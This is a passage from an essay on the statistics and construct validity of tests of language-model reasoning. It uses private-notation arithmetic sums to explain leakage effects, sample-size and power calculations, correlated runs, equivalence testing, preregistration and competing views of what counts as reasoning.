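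X's errors have at least two causes. If it misread each of the eight symbols 1% of the time, it would score about 92% with neutral strings (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), which matches its actual score. Misreading symbols at that rate can't explain why it loses another 10 points when familiar words form a question. Difficult notation can't explain the loss either, because the words are the same in both conditions.

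The wrong answers provide a second check. Suppose 12 of X's 40 wrong answers to the question version are "eight" or the equivalent default answer for another question. The chance rate is the share of wrong answers that match those same defaults when the words are reassigned. If 1 of 20 matches, the default share is 30% against a chance rate of 5%. Out of all 200 sums in each version, that is 12 against 1, a difference that would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The chance rate can be much higher in other tests, especially those with only two possible answers.

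X also gave 28 other wrong answers to the question version, compared with 19 for the reassigned words. These errors could reflect De Leeuw and colleagues' "hidden effect", but a difference of nine in 200 could easily be chance. The data would therefore support leakage that supplies the default answer, but would not show whether the hidden effect also occurred.

### How many sums are enough?

Two numbers determine the size of the experiment. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions. For separate sets of sums with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes

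*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.960 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and *n* is 197 sums per condition. A common variant, which pools the two accuracies when calculating the risk of a false alarm, gives 199. By the same variant, a fall from 90% to 85% takes 686.

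The test needs fewer sums if both conditions use the same ones, because some sums are hard in any notation and comparing each sum with itself removes that variation. If scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 103 sums are enough to detect the fall from 90% to 80%.

All of this assumes that the items are independent, and repeated runs of the same sentence are not. De Leeuw and colleagues ran five sentences ten times each at every level. If *m* is the number of runs per sentence and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same sentence, then

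effective number of items = total runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent items per level is effectively 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine. GPT-4o's fall from 94% with random letters to 40% with short questions would still stand out. Its fall from 82% to 60% would be only about one standard error, which chance often produces.

The mistake is common and can be large. When Miller accounted for many questions in the DROP reading test being about the same passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. When a test includes several paraphrases of each question, that paper resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. Here, the right unit to resample is the whole sentence.

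Repeated runs are still useful because they average out the variation in a model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so adding new sums reduces the variance more than rerunning old ones.

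Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at the usual temperature may always get it right at zero, and it may always get wrong a question that it used to get right 40% of the time. Miller shows that this can increase the variation between questions and even shift the average.

Five conditions also allow ten pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, corrects for all the pairs, including those a researcher might leave out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a repeated-measures analysis, which handles several sets of scores on the same questions at once. Its examples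 compare models, but scores on the same sums in five notations have the same structure. Choosing the effects of novelty and leakage as the main comparisons beforehand keeps the correction small.

### When no difference appears

A model can't show a leakage effect on sums it always gets right or always gets wrong. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on De Leeuw and colleagues' first four levels, so its scores there couldn't show whether some symbols were harder for it than others. Researchers can use a small pilot with neutral strings to find a suitable difficulty, such as one where the model is right about 90% of the time. If addition is too easy, multiplying the two numbers makes the task harder without lengthening the sentence.

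Even at a suitable difficulty, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two accuracies are the same. Model Y scored 80% both with the question and with the reassigned words, but with 200 separate sums in each condition, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points, so Y could have a five-point leakage effect that was not detected in this experiment.

In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the conditions differ until the data show otherwise. They first choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say five points. They conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. This is the same as testing against each limit separately at the 5% level. Y's result fails this test. If there were truly no difference, Y would need about 1,100 sums per condition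 to have an 80% chance of passing, or about half that with paired sums and a correlation of 0.5. Li would have needed a test of this kind to conclude that reasoning models kept the same accuracy on renamed proofs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method by Kaplan that fixes these limits in advance and adds two checks on the experiment itself. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions. Running the reassigned words twice should give a difference near zero, and a large difference would mean something is wrong with the procedure. The second is a positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist. For the leakage test, researchers could give the model the spider question without a dictionary and check that the scoring program recognises "8", "eight" and "eight legs" as the default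 answer.

### Predictions before results

Someone who has seen the results can usually find a reason why they fit their view. Before the first run, the researchers should therefore publish the prompts, the number of sums, the main comparisons, the default answer to each question and the rules for excluding replies. They should state in advance, for example, whether they will rerun replies that hit the length limit or count them as wrong.

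The two sides should also agree on what result would prove each of them wrong. A sceptic could predict a leakage effect of at least five points, and a defender an effect of less than five. Model X's effect was 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 16.9 if the two sets of sums are treated as independent. The interval excludes zero, so there is leakage, but it includes values below five, so the defender hasn't clearly lost. Pairing the sums, with a correlation of 0.5, would narrow the interval to about 5 to 15, which puts its lower end right at the five-point threshold. The two sides should therefore also agree on how many more sums to run if the result is inconclusive, because adding sums until one side wins would raise the risk of a false alarm.

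Zimmerman and colleagues, for example, made two specific predictions. They expected rare letter pairs to be least common after a prompt that didn't mention them, more common after one that listed them, and most common after one that told the model to use them. They also expected the list alone to have some effect, although a model that followed rules perfectly would have ignored it. Both predictions held for four of the five models. For the fifth, a Llama model without instruction tuning, telling it to use the pairs had no clear effect beyond that of listing them.

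### From a score to a claim about reasoning

Suppose a model passes the test, with high accuracy in all five conditions and a leakage effect within the agreed limits. It has applied the rules of a private notation to sums. Whether that shows it can reason depends on the test's construct validity, meaning how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself.

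Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. When a term is contested, the reviewers suggest also stating what it excludes, such as repeating memorised answers in a test of reasoning.

They also describe a check that compares tests with one another. A valid measure should agree with other measures of the same thing and not simply correlate with measures of something else. Models with a large leakage effect on private sums should therefore also tend to have a high Leak-Rate. If the effect instead rose with skill at ordinary arithmetic, the test would probably be measuring that skill.

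Validity also depends on what one means by reasoning, on which there are three main positions. The first is that success would still be statistical imitation. Floridi and colleagues hold this view, as does Højer (2025) in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Højer treats a model as a function from the preceding text to the probabilities of the next token. Its apparent reasoning then reflects regularities that hold approximately when the wording changes, with no guarantee of logical consistency. A high score is compatible with this view, but if the regularities are only approximate, errors should return with harder sums or stranger dictionaries. A sceptic can predict where those errors will appear, and without such a prediction the two sides disagree only about what to call the process.

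The second position, which Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue for in *Exactness at Inference*, is that a system generalises beyond its training data only if it uses a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. For example, a network that has learned to approximate squaring between −3 and 3 goes wrong outside that range, however small its errors inside it, whereas a system that actually squares its input is right everywhere. By this standard, high accuracy on new cases isn't enough to show that a system generalises. They say their criterion would be refuted if a system of the kind they criticise gave exactly the right answers, with no decline in accuracy, on new kinds of input chosen to defeat it.

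They deserve credit for naming such a result, but no finite test can fully establish it. A thousand sums without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. People also make slips when they add by hand, and if they can still have the right rule, then occasional errors can't prove that a model lacks it.

Li and Webb's small models support the demand to examine a model's internals, since association and abstraction could produce the same accuracy. But misleading symbols also exposed some of the models that relied on association, so a well-chosen behavioural test can sometimes distinguish the two without examining internals.

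The third position accepts robust rule application as reasoning, or at least as competence, whatever the mechanism. For Millière and Rathkopf, a model with a general method for addition would be competent at it, even if no human adds that way, but a model that looked up every sum in a giant memorised table wouldn't be, because it couldn't handle a sum missing from the table. They warn against including humans' physical make-up in the definition of an ability, because models would then lack the ability by definition, whatever an experiment showed. Kempt and Lavie similarly propose asking whether a model's reasoning is human-level rather than human-like.

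This position is the one the five-condition test could refute most directly, because a large leakage effect would contradict robustness. It still needs a numerical threshold for "robust". In De Leeuw and colleagues' experiment, o1's accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the symbols formed a short question. Nobody had stated beforehand how large a fall would count as a failure, so readers can cite the same result as evidence for or against rule application.
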